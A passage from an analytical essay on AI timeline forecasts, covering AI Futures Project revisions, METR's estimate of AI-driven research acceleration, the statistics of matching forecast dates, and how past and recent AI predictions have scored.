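| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | around the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | All the group's forecasters | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

Lifland's two dates from April 2026 come from *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026), an article on the minor news site AI Productivity, but they are consistent with the group's statement that he moved about as far as Kokotajlo. One of Kokotajlo's four reasons for moving his date was that he now required a horizon of one year instead of three. This change removes 1.6 doublings, which would take between 140 and 311 days at the rates above, so it explains at most a little over half of his shift.

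By August the group had lost some of its faith in time horizons. Besides the disagreement over shrinking doublings, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives another reason: nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. Its authors now gave most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made them twice as fast. He took away 1, because a speed-up of 1 means no help at all, and thought the remainder doubled every five months. He placed the automated coder at a 20-fold speed-up, so

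doublings = log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 4.2

4.2 × 5 months = 21 months, which leads to May 2028

The target is easier to understand than a horizon, but the starting value is harder to measure. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 found an average speed-up of 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. An earlier METR study found speed-ups as low as 1.04, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. With a starting value of 1.04, the same calculation gives spring 2030.

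### Grading the scenario's pace

Because *AI 2027* contains dated predictions, it can also be compared with events and the rest of its timeline stretched to match. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. In August the group put the pace at 70–90%.

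The group's projections fit a scenario in which AI takes over coding about 21 months after April 2025:

| Pace relative to *AI 2027* | Months needed | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 23 | March 2027 |
| 75% | 28 | August 2027 |
| 65% | 32 | December 2027 |
| 60% | 35 | March 2028 |

At 65%, superintelligence would follow in mid-2029 instead of late 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected an even later date, because companies cannot keep increasing computing power and staff as fast as they have.

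The percentage depends on how the predictions are selected, graded and averaged. In the February grading, averaging over categories gave 58–66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors graded their own work, and for the August figure they dropped some predictions whose dates had passed. They also recorded clear misses. The scenario predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but they saw no sign of this. Public attention to AI, as measured by the survey they had chosen, had hardly grown.

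Stretching the timetable also assumes that one pace applies to everything. If AI is on schedule at coding but late at research judgement, the average pace could stay at 75% while the milestone that depends on judgement arrives years late.

### The November 2026 revision

In November, the *AI 2027* scenario looked too slow on one measure. METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, it multiplies the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.7. According to Lifland and colleagues, the scenario does not reach that figure until five months later. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their August model, which was the most aggressive, the chance of reaching it by November was less than 4%.

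They responded by extrapolating several quantities to the point at which AI would replace researchers:

| What they extended or adjusted | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI carries out | late 2027 |
| Speed-up of software research per point of a capability index | July or December 2027 |
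| Speed-up that employees report | mid-2028 |
| Their full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

All of them now expect the superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. So 2027 is no longer just their most likely year, although the milestone is different and the evidence is newer than the title.

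The dates in this table agree partly because most of them depend on the same company's recent progress, which is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main estimate as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

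If the true figure is 1.4 and AI is responsible for 80% of it, AI's contribution is 1.4^0.8, or 1.3, instead of 1.7. This would still be an acceleration, but it would give much less reason to abandon the August forecast. METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

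The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the revision goes in the right direction but too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also complains that many forecasters needed METR's report to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. He may be right, but a company's claims about its own progress deserve some doubt until outsiders have checked them. His wider range fits the evidence better than a forecast centred on 2027, because a small error in estimating how fast AI is accelerating can move the date by a year or more.

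## How much evidence a numerical coincidence gives

Different methods of predicting when transformative AI will arrive sometimes give the same year. A list of historical milestones, a projection of computing power and a trend in task length all give 2027. A survey of AI researchers, a panel of superforecasters and a model of world output all give 2047. These matches could still be coincidences, even with this many methods.

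When methods give matching dates, the match supports those dates only to the extent that it is more likely if the methods track the truth than if they don't. A method tracks the truth if its dates tend to fall near the year the event happens. For typical AI forecasts, a match is less than twice as likely if the methods track the truth as if they don't (a likelihood ratio below 2), and the ratio drops almost to 1 if someone found the match by searching a list of dates.

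### Two dates in the same year

Suppose two independent methods date the same event, each with a standard error of 8 years. (Roodman's 95% range for his model of world output, 2031 to 2063, implies a standard error of about this size.) The gap between the two dates then has a standard deviation of √(8² + 8²), or 11.3 years, and the methods give the same or neighbouring calendar years about 10.5% of the time.

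Now suppose both methods are worthless, and each is equally likely to give any of 50 years. Of the 2,500 possible pairs, 50 are the same year twice and 98 are neighbouring years, so

chance of a match = (50 + 98) / 2,500 = 5.9%

likelihood ratio = 10.5 / 5.9 = 1.8

Someone who had thought it an even bet that the methods work should now put the chance at 1.8 / 2.8, or 64%. The ratio depends mainly on how precise the methods are:

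| Standard error of each method | Chance of a match if both work | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 70% | 12 |
| 2 years | 40% | 6.8 |
| 4 years | 21% | 3.5 |
| 8 years | 10.5% | 1.8 |
| 15 years | 5.6% | 0.95 |

In the last row, a match is slight evidence against the methods, because methods that worked but were that imprecise would give dates spread more widely than dates chosen at random from a 50-year range.

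A match also doesn't make the estimate more precise. If both methods work and both give 2040, their average has a standard error of 8 / √2, or 5.7 years, and the 95% range runs from about 2029 to 2051. The range would be just as wide if the methods had given 2035 and 2045.

This calculation assumes that the forecasts are independent, which AI forecasts rarely are. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the second forecaster ended up with the first one's year because of something they had both read. A match then happens 0.3 + 0.7 × 10.5% = 37% of the time if the methods work and 0.3 + 0.7 × 5.9% = 34% if they don't, so the ratio falls to 1.1. Forecasters can influence each other without deliberate copying. For example, Legg took up AGI after reading Kurzweil, and AI Impacts' survey invitations link to its earlier surveys.

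Rounding gives people more matches to be impressed by, but it doesn't make a match more informative. If both forecasters round to the nearest five years, worthless methods give the same year 10% of the time instead of 2%. Methods that work, with a standard error of 8 years, do so 17% of the time instead of 3.5%. With or without rounding, a match is a little under 1.8 times as likely if the methods work as if they are worthless.

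### Finding the match first

The ratio of 1.8 applies if somebody chose the two methods before seeing their dates. More often, people see many dates and notice two that agree. This is the birthday problem. According to MathWorld, 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday, and 14 are enough if birthdays a day apart also count. With 50 possible years instead of 365 days, even fewer dates are enough.

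| Dates scattered evenly over 50 years | Pairs | Some pair shares a year | Some pair is in the same or neighbouring years | Some year has three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2% | 6% | – |
| 5 | 10 | 19% | 47% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 45 | 62% | 96% | 4% |
| 20 | 190 | 99% | over 99.9% | 32% |
| 30 | 435 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 72% |

Ten worthless methods therefore produce a close pair 96% of the time. Even if ten good methods always produced one, the likelihood ratio would be only 1 / 0.96, or 1.04, and a 50% probability that the methods are good would rise to 51%.

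A reader can learn much more from the whole list than from its closest pair. Ten dates scattered over 50 years have a standard deviation of about 14 years. If ten forecasts of the same event had a standard deviation of 8 years instead, the ratio in favour of methods with an 8-year error would be about 13. That figure would be usable only if the forecasters were independent and the ten forecasts were chosen before anyone looked at them.

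*Methods for Studying Coincidences* (Diaconis and Mosteller, 1989) defines a coincidence as "a surprising concurrence of events, perceived as meaningfully related, with no apparent causal connection". It uses four principles to explain why coincidences are so common, and all four apply to AI dates. There may be a hidden cause, such as a book that both forecasters read. People remember the forecasts that matched and forget the others. Many different outcomes would have counted as a match, including near misses. Even very unlikely things happen when there are enough opportunities for them.

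MathWorld's *Law of Truly Large Numbers* gives an example of the last principle. The mathematician J. E. Littlewood called an event surprising if it had a one-in-a-million chance. If each of 250 million Americans has one opportunity a day for one, about 91,000 such events will happen in a year, close to the 100,000 that Diaconis and Mosteller estimated.

Dates that look special are common for the same reason. Of the fifty years from 2026 to 2075, ten are multiples of five and six are prime numbers. 2048 is a power of two, and 2047 is one less than a power of two. The years 2036, 2043 and 2056 are the centenaries of Alan Turing's paper on computable numbers, the first mathematical model of a neural network and the workshop that gave AI its name. That makes 21 special years out of 50, and counting birthdays or Friday the thirteenths would add more special dates. Being special doesn't make a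 year more likely to be the one when transformative AI arrives, so a special date has a likelihood ratio of 1.

### What the matches at 2047 and 2027 are worth

The median date for high-level machine intelligence in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 2047. The superforecasters surveyed in 2026 gave the same median for AGI, and 2047 is also the median year in which Roodman's model of world output reaches infinity. This three-way match is less impressive than it looks, because thirty scattered dates would produce one 72% of the time, and people have published far more than thirty dates for AI.

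The three dates also refer to different events. If two events happen five years apart, perfect forecasts of them will also be five years apart. We should therefore not expect good forecasts of different events to give exactly the same date.

The match disappears with newer or more comparable figures. The researchers' date has since moved to 2042, the superforecasters' would be later without the assumption that AGI arrives this century, and Roodman's becomes about 2051 if his curve restarts from 2026.

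Besides the three routes already mentioned, others lead to 2027 or close to it. The 1960 population curve ends in late 2026, Amodei named 2026 or 2027, and the AI Futures Project's latest median for a superhuman AI researcher is 2027.

The population curve adds no evidence, because population growth stopped following it in the 1960s. Korotayev's curve through Panov's milestones adds none either, even for a reader who believes milestones can predict AI. Its 95% interval, from about 2000 to 2075, implies a standard error of 19 years. If a method with that error and one with an error of 8 years both worked, they would match 5.8% of the time, compared with 5.9% for two worthless methods.

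The other routes to 2027 use evidence about AI, but they overlap heavily. Amodei, Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo all used to work at OpenAI, and they were watching the same models improve. People who expect AI soon also have few years to choose from. If two such forecasters in 2025 had each picked a year at random from 2026 to 2031, they would have picked the same or neighbouring years 44% of the time (16 of 36 combinations). Even if good forecasters always matched this closely, the likelihood ratio could not exceed 2.3. The agreement therefore adds little to the case for 2027, which rests on the measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research.

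### Two parodies

It takes very little to produce a date. In *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026), the blogger Cam Pedersen fits hyperbolas to five measures of AI progress and announces a singularity on a Tuesday in 2034, with a countdown to the millisecond. The measures are scores on MMLU (an exam for language models), the amount of text a dollar buys from a model, the time between major releases, the share of code written with the assistant Copilot, and the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI. The curve for each measure is

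y = k / (t* − t) + c

where k and c are constants for that measure and t* is the year in which the curve reaches infinity.

Pedersen first looked for the single t* that best fit all five measures, but found none because the fit kept improving as the date got later. The result was always the latest date the program could search. This happened because a hyperbola with a distant t* is almost a straight line, and straight lines fit noisy data well.

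Pedersen then counted a measure only if its own fit was best at some finite date. Only the measure based on papers about emergence qualified, so it alone determines the predicted Tuesday. The Copilot series has two data points and its curve has two adjustable constants, so it fits perfectly whatever the date. After a reader pointed out three wrong exam scores, Pedersen corrected them and got the same date to the millisecond.

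Requiring a series to have a best date guarantees that any series that passes will supply one. If a series with no real limit had a 20% chance of passing because of noise, at least one of five such series would pass 1 − 0.8^5 = 67% of the time. Pedersen jokingly concludes that the machines are improving steadily and only people's excitement is accelerating.

Another parody plots the releases of numbered GPT models after GPT-4, leaving out GPT-4.1 because it came out after GPT-4.5. The gaps between releases shrink. On a curve through them, OpenAI would release a model every day by September 2032 and every second by 2048, and the parody places the singularity somewhere between those dates. The gaps on this curve halve about once a year but never reach zero, so the date depends entirely on how short a gap the author considers absurd. If the threshold were one model a week, the date would be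 around the beginning of 2030.

The parody also counts applicants to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. It starts from 3,000 in early 2025, doubles the number every year and assumes that a tenth of humanity will have applied within three years of AGI. The author gets 2039 for AGI, but the eighteen doublings required end in early 2043, which would give 2040. A third method extrapolates how often books use the word "apocalypse" until it is as common as "war" was in 1943, which happens in 2139.

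These silly dates agree with serious ones, so a reader who saw only the years could not tell which came from jokes. Pedersen's 2034 is also the AI Futures Model's central date for superintelligence. The midpoint between a model a day and a model a second is 2040, a year after the date from MATS applicants. Schmidhuber's Omega is also 2040, as is the median Cotra gave in 2022.

### When a coincidence deserves attention

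Scientists have nevertheless made discoveries by taking coincidences seriously. According to *Coincidence Judgment in Causal Reasoning*, a coincidence suggests that an unknown mechanism may be at work, and people attribute the coincidence to chance if they search and find no better explanation.

The psychologists Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2001), in *Randomness and Coincidences*, measure the strength of a coincidence with the logarithm of a likelihood ratio:

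strength = log [P(data if a regular process produced them) / P(data if chance did)]

Four strangers all born on 4 October would be a striking coincidence, but four born on 14 May, 8 July, 21 August and 25 December respectively would not. Both outcomes have the same probability under chance, 1 in 365^4, or about 1 in 18 billion. The first is striking because a process connected with a particular day, such as a birthday club, would often produce it and would almost never produce the second. An improbable outcome is evidence against chance only if another explanation would make it more probable.

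Even a high ratio may not be enough to make a new explanation probable. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2007), in *From mere coincidences to meaningful discoveries*, recall that on 11 September 2002, a year after the attacks on the World Trade Center, a New York lottery drew the numbers 9, 1 and 1. A fair draw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing that result. If the prior chance that someone had rigged the draw to get it was one in a million, a ratio of 1,000 raises it to only about one in a thousand. Griffiths and Tenenbaum define a coincidence as an event that supports a new explanation, but not strongly enough to overcome its low prior probability. In their experiments, people judged the strength of coincidences quite well. They think people go wrong by overestimating the new explanation's prior plausibility. How persuasive a match between a milestone curve and an AI forecast should be therefore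 depends partly on how likely it was, before anyone saw the match, that history follows a regular schedule.

They contrast two patterns on the map of London. In 1854 the physician John Snow found that cholera deaths clustered tightly around a water pump in Soho. During the Second World War, many Londoners believed that German flying bombs were falling in clusters. After the war, R. D. Clarke divided 144 square miles of south London into small squares, counted the 537 bombs that had hit them, and found that the distribution matched what chance would produce. Snow had already argued that bad air did not spread cholera, and he suspected the pump before he collected the addresses of the dead, whereas the Londoners started from the apparent pattern.

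A coincidence is most worth pursuing if somebody predicted it, the match is precise, the rule behind it is simple, and a known mechanism could produce it. Few coincidences have all four features, and there are examples in physics of what happens when some are missing.

In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found a formula for the wavelengths of the light that hydrogen gives off. It uses one measured constant and a whole number n:

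wavelength = 364.56 × n² / (n² − 4) nanometres

| n | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 656.21 | 656.21 |
| 4 | 486.08 | 486.07 |
| 5 | 434.00 | 434.01 |
| 6 | 410.13 | 410.12 |

Balmer knew these four lines and calculated a fifth, at 397.0 nanometres. A colleague then told him that astronomers had already seen it. Nobody knew why the formula worked until 1913, when Niels Bohr explained it by proposing that an electron in an atom can only have certain orbits. The statistician I. J. Good points out in *A Quantal Hypothesis for Hadrons and the Judging of Physical Numerology* that Bohr devised the explanation after someone had shown him the formula. The formula's simplicity, extreme precision and correct prediction made up for the missing mechanism.

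The astronomer Arthur Eddington had less luck with the mass of the proton, which is 1836.15 times that of the electron. He derived the number from a theory in which 136 had a special role, as the ratio of the two solutions of

10x² − 136x + (137/136)^(5/6) = 0

This gives 1836.34, which agreed with experiments when he published it but no longer does. Replacing the last term with 1 would have given 1847.6, so the match depended on a small and rather odd correction. Good suspects that Eddington's explanations came mostly from searching for numerical matches and attaching a theory to them.

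Good proposed a rough score for such formulas: the number of correct digits minus a measure of complexity, which is higher the less likely someone would be to try that combination of numbers and operations. Each additional point makes the odds that the formula means something ten times higher. Eddington's equation has 4.0 correct digits and a complexity of 7.5, so it scores −3.5, or odds of about 3,000 to 1 against its meaning anything. A formula of Good's own from 1960 scores −4.4.

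Of the seven proposals he graded for this ratio, only 6π^5, published in 1951, has a positive score. It equals 1836.12, which has 4.7 correct digits, and its complexity is 3.8, giving odds of about 8 to 1 in favour. Good thought it had been better than an even bet when it appeared. More exact measurements since then differ from it by about 900 standard errors, so it is at best an approximation, and nobody has found a reason for it.

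Good admits that the complexity score depends heavily on his own judgement of which numbers are simple. But it accounts for the complexity of the formula behind a result, which people leave out when they compare AI dates. A forecaster who can choose the data, the curve, the threshold and the definition has a complicated formula, even if the result is a single year.

Even a very precise match can mislead. Good mentions that e raised to the power π√67/3 equals the number of feet in a mile to within one part in 300 million. Number theory explains why the result is so close to a whole number, but its match with the length of a mile is a coincidence.

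A correct prediction can also mislead. The Titius–Bode law, from the 18th century, puts the planets at 0.4, 0.7, 1.0, 1.6, 2.8, 5.2, 10 and 19.6 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. It fitted the known planets fairly well except for a gap at 2.8. In 1781 William Herschel discovered Uranus at 19.2, and in 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi found the dwarf planet Ceres at 2.77. The law seemed to have passed two real tests. But it put the next planet at 38.8, and Neptune, discovered in 1846, is at 30.1.

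Good warns against rejecting such rules completely. In 1815 William Prout proposed that all atomic weights are multiples of hydrogen's. If he had been entirely wrong, about 10 of the 49 atomic weights in a modern table should lie within 0.1 of a whole number, but 27 do. The weights aren't exact multiples, but atoms do consist of protons and neutrons with nearly equal masses. The 1960 population curve may be similar. Its date was wrong, but the loop between people and inventions could still explain why growth sped up for so long.

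The best precedent for trusting agreement between methods is the French physicist Jean Perrin's argument that molecules are real. Several different methods had given him similar values for Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. Most of his values lay between 6 and 7.5 × 10^23. If a faulty method could have given anything from 10^22 to 10^25, with each factor of ten equally likely, it would have landed in that range only log(7.5 / 6) / log(1,000) ≈ 3% of the time. Each further method that landed there would have a likelihood ratio of up to about 30, compared with 1.8 for a match between two AI dates. Perrin's methods also relied on different physics, so one mistake was unlikely to affect them all.

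Kokotajlo's three methods for dating the automated coder come closest to this among AI forecasts. All three date the same milestone, and there are plausible reasons to expect longer tasks, faster programmers and higher revenue before it. But he guessed all the inputs himself, and even separate groups with sealed answers would need precise methods for a match to be strong evidence. A match between two groups named in advance would have a ratio of nearly 7 if each date had a standard error of two years, but only 1.8 if the errors were eight years.

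## How past dates turned out, and how to judge a new one

People have published dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do "within twenty years", by 1985. In the same year I. J. Good, who later graded formulas for the mass of the proton, predicted that an ultraintelligent machine, far more intelligent than any person, would exist by 2000. Timelines Wiki lists both predictions. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, though he later disputed the quotation.

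People remember the boldest predictions, and there were many others, so these failures are limited evidence for the sceptics' claim that AI researchers always expect AI too soon. *Forecasting AI Progress* cites a count of around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI made by 2018, and mentions 19 surveys, the earliest published in 1972.

In the early 1970s the computer scientist Donald Michie surveyed 63 researchers. Their answers suggest that most did not expect human-level AI within the next forty years, and they were right. The forty-year figure is rough, because Michie apparently gave them no option between twenty and fifty years. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares his survey with six early public statements. His respondents expected AI later than the people who made those statements, so Simon and Minsky were poor guides to what their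 colleagues thought. The respondents were also not much more optimistic than researchers in modern surveys.

### A collection of 95 predictions

The best-known attempt to study such dates systematically is *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), an analysis of 95 predictions. According to AI Impacts (2015), the predictions came from a collection that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had gathered for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded.

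Few of the people in the collection had given a median date, so Armstrong and Sotala had to turn each statement into a single year. For a survey, they used the median expert's answer, so Michie's 63 respondents counted as one prediction, the same as one person's remark. The original collection also ignored statements that AI would not arrive before some date, which biased it somewhat towards early dates.

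AI Impacts later recoded the collection with two years instead of one. The first is the earliest year by which a person was on record as thinking AI more likely than not, and the second is the latest year by which they thought it less likely than not. Both years can mislead. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives the example of somebody who says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000. Their earliest "likely" year is recorded as 3000, although they probably expected AI long before then.

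Armstrong and Sotala's coding gave a median of 2030 and a mean of 2040. Recoding gave medians of 2037 and 2033, with a mean of 2067 in both cases. Recoding moved the median by at most seven years but the mean by 27, because a few very late dates pull the mean up.

Armstrong and Sotala found that experts and non-experts alike most often predict that AI will arrive in 15 to 25 years. If people had known something about the true date, those who spoke in 1960 should have predicted waits about fifty years longer than those who spoke in 2010. The preference for a wait of about twenty years suggests that people start from a length of time that feels reasonable.

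One explanation is that a distant date is safe. A forecaster who says "thirty years" gets credit for raising the subject and will have retired by the time anyone can check. Armstrong writes in the blog post *AI timeline predictions* that thirty years had seemed too long to him, because so few people check predictions and a forecaster only has to wait until they forget. A peak at 15 to 25 years did fit the data better than one at 20 to 30. A related idea, the Maes–Garreau law, is that people expect a technology to arrive just within their own lifetimes. Schmidhuber suspected he had done this with Omega.

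Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts', but this finding has held up less well. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a mistake in building and reading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Their public data did not separate experts from non-experts, which revealed the mistake. The correction removes this comparison as evidence that experts do no better than anyone else, but it doesn't show that experts predict AI well. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, still rated expert judgement about AI dates as poor. They also drew on case studies in which experts were generally overconfident and models did better than expert judgement.

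They had also reported that current predictions look just like past ones that failed. But a prediction made in 1972 could have failed by 2012 only if it named a date less than forty years ahead. A forecaster who said sixty years was not yet wrong, so a list of failed predictions leaves out the cautious ones. AI Impacts points out that comparing failed predictions with all predictions is different from comparing old predictions with new ones.

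Public statements seem to give slightly earlier dates than surveys do. AI Impacts (2015) very roughly estimates the gap at less than a decade and recommends trusting surveys more. This is sensible, because people who expect AI soon have more reason to announce their predictions than people who expect little to happen for fifty years.

### Whether AI is always the same distance away

People often complain that AI has always been twenty or thirty years away. To test this, we can plot the dates a forecaster predicts against the dates they made the predictions. The line has a slope of 1 if the forecaster always says "twenty years", 0 if they stick to the same date, and a negative slope if they move the date earlier over time.

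| Forecaster | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody who always says "twenty years" | 1985 (made in 1965) | 2046 (made in 2026) | 1 |
| Legg | 2028 (2009) | 2028 (2026) | 0 |
| AI Impacts' surveys, every task | 2061 (2016) | 2042 (December 2024) | about −2 |
| Kokotajlo, AGI | 2070 (2018) | December 2030 (January 2026) | about −5 |

The complaint fits the old statements better than the recent ones. Among researchers surveyed by AI Impacts, the expected wait fell from 45 years to about 17. In the earliest estimate AI Futures Project could find from Kokotajlo, he put AGI 52 years away, and by January 2026 he put it five years away.

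A negative slope doesn't make the new date correct, since a forecaster can overreact to news as well as ignore it. The slope can also change. Many forecasters, including Kokotajlo, moved their dates later during 2025. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* gives one reason. People had hoped that training AI systems on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding, would also make them better at messier work, but during the year it became clear that this mostly wasn't happening. Those forecasters were responding to evidence rather than repeating a comfortable number.

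The choice of starting point can also create a trend. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away and in October 2026 that it was two to three, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). If we take the middle of each range, his date appears to have moved from mid-2033 to spring 2029, about four years earlier in ten months. But he had already given a date close to the latest one in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, an interview with Kantrowitz (2025).

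| When Hassabis spoke | What he said | Date implied |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Probably three to five years | 2028–2030 |
| December 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| January 2026 | Five to ten years | 2031–2036 |
| About the start of June 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028–2029 |

From January 2025 to October 2026, the middle of Hassabis's range moved by three months, from January to April 2029. A journalist who starts from December 2025 instead would think his forecast was quickly getting earlier. Hassabis himself describes his view as steady. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* reports that he considers AGI "pretty much on track" with a twenty-year forecast Legg made in 2010.

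Hassabis may not have been dating the same event each time. In January 2025 he spoke only of cognitive abilities. His January 2026 definition, which Marcus (2026) quotes in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, required the creativity of an Einstein or a Picasso and also physical intelligence, such as an athlete's control of the body. Hassabis said robotics was still far from that. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, agrees with the slower forecast. That month Hassabis also told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI would probably need one or two more big breakthroughs, which nobody can schedule.

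According to the Free Press Journal (2026), news outlets disagree about what Hassabis said earlier in the year. They also disagree about the test he proposes for AGI. In the Free Press Journal's version, an AI limited to what people knew by 1911 has to derive general relativity. In Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026), the AI is limited to what people knew by 1901 and has to make Einstein's discoveries of 1905.

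Most of his ranges also lack a probability. One exception is a 2025 interview in which he gave perhaps a 50% chance of AGI in the next five to ten years, according to Yeniçağ's *Nobel ödüllü Google Deepmind CEO'su Demis Hassabis'ten kritik yapay genel zeka öngörüsü*.

### Why a receding date need not be a mistake

Even a forecaster with a slope of exactly 1 may be reasoning correctly. A radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in the next minute however long it has already lasted, so its median remaining life never gets shorter. Suppose AGI depends on a discovery that could come at any time, at a constant rate of 0.07 a year (about a 7% chance each year). Then

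median wait = ln(2) / 0.07 = 9.9 years

In 2026 a forecaster's median date for AGI is late 2036. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2031, the median becomes late 2041. The forecaster has said "about ten years" all along without being inconsistent.

A long run of receding dates still counts against the forecaster. Suppose people had always given AI a median wait of twenty years, starting with Simon in 1965. If they had been right about the rate, the chance of still having no such AI 61 years later would be

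2^(−61/20) = 12%

With a median wait of sixty years, the chance would be 2^(−61/60), or 49%. Sixty-one years without AI are therefore about four times as likely under the slower rate. This is a reason to distrust the habit of predicting AI in twenty years, but it is far from conclusive, and it is weaker when forecasters have measurements of progress that Simon lacked.

### How recent forecasts have scored

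No one can yet check a forecast of AGI in the 2030s, but some earlier forecasts about AI can be compared with what happened. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, does this for 18 months of forecasts. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and that experts did better but still underestimated it. He found that AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, since what they said would happen in six months tended to take six to 18.

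| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (programming problems) at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in spring 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
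| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most other forecasters on the first two questions, so their forecasts missed by even more. The largest error was about mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though checking it could take years. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027.

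Todd blames his misses on two mistakes. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also extended benchmark scores in a straight line. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in one period, adding two points per period gives 10% after three more periods, while doubling each period gives 32%.

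He has a stake in the result. He was on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, and in March 2025 he published an article arguing there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. A finding that almost everyone's forecasts were too slow makes that article look better. But he reports his own misses in detail, and anyone can check the outcomes.

The timing of the comparison is a bigger problem, because Todd published it in October 2026 and several of the forecasts were for the end of the year. A forecast of $90 billion by December can be proved too low in July, but nobody can be sure that a forecast is too high until December. Grading early therefore finds the forecasts that were too low before those that were too high. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies, which he thinks may be too high, was still open.

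The five misses in the table also aren't separate findings, because a forecaster who misjudged only the pace of progress since 2024 would miss on mathematics, programming and task length.

Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effects on total output or employment by now. The record therefore gives a reason to move dates for AI's abilities earlier, but much less reason to move dates for its economic effects.

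Other scorekeepers chose different questions and got very different results. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions. By August, five of its twelve predictions had been settled, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The other four were all too optimistic, including Amodei's claim that AI would write 90% of code and Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Prominent predictions are usually bold, so we should expect a low success rate from such a list.

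In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus gives himself 16 out of 17 for his confident predictions about 2025, which covered such things as whether language models would be reliable and whether AI companies would make a profit. Marcus could be right that companies lost money and AI agents made mistakes, and Todd could also be right that AI advanced quickly on benchmarks over the same period. A reader who knows only that a forecaster has a good record can't tell whether the questions had anything to do with AGI.

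### From short-term accuracy to a date for AGI

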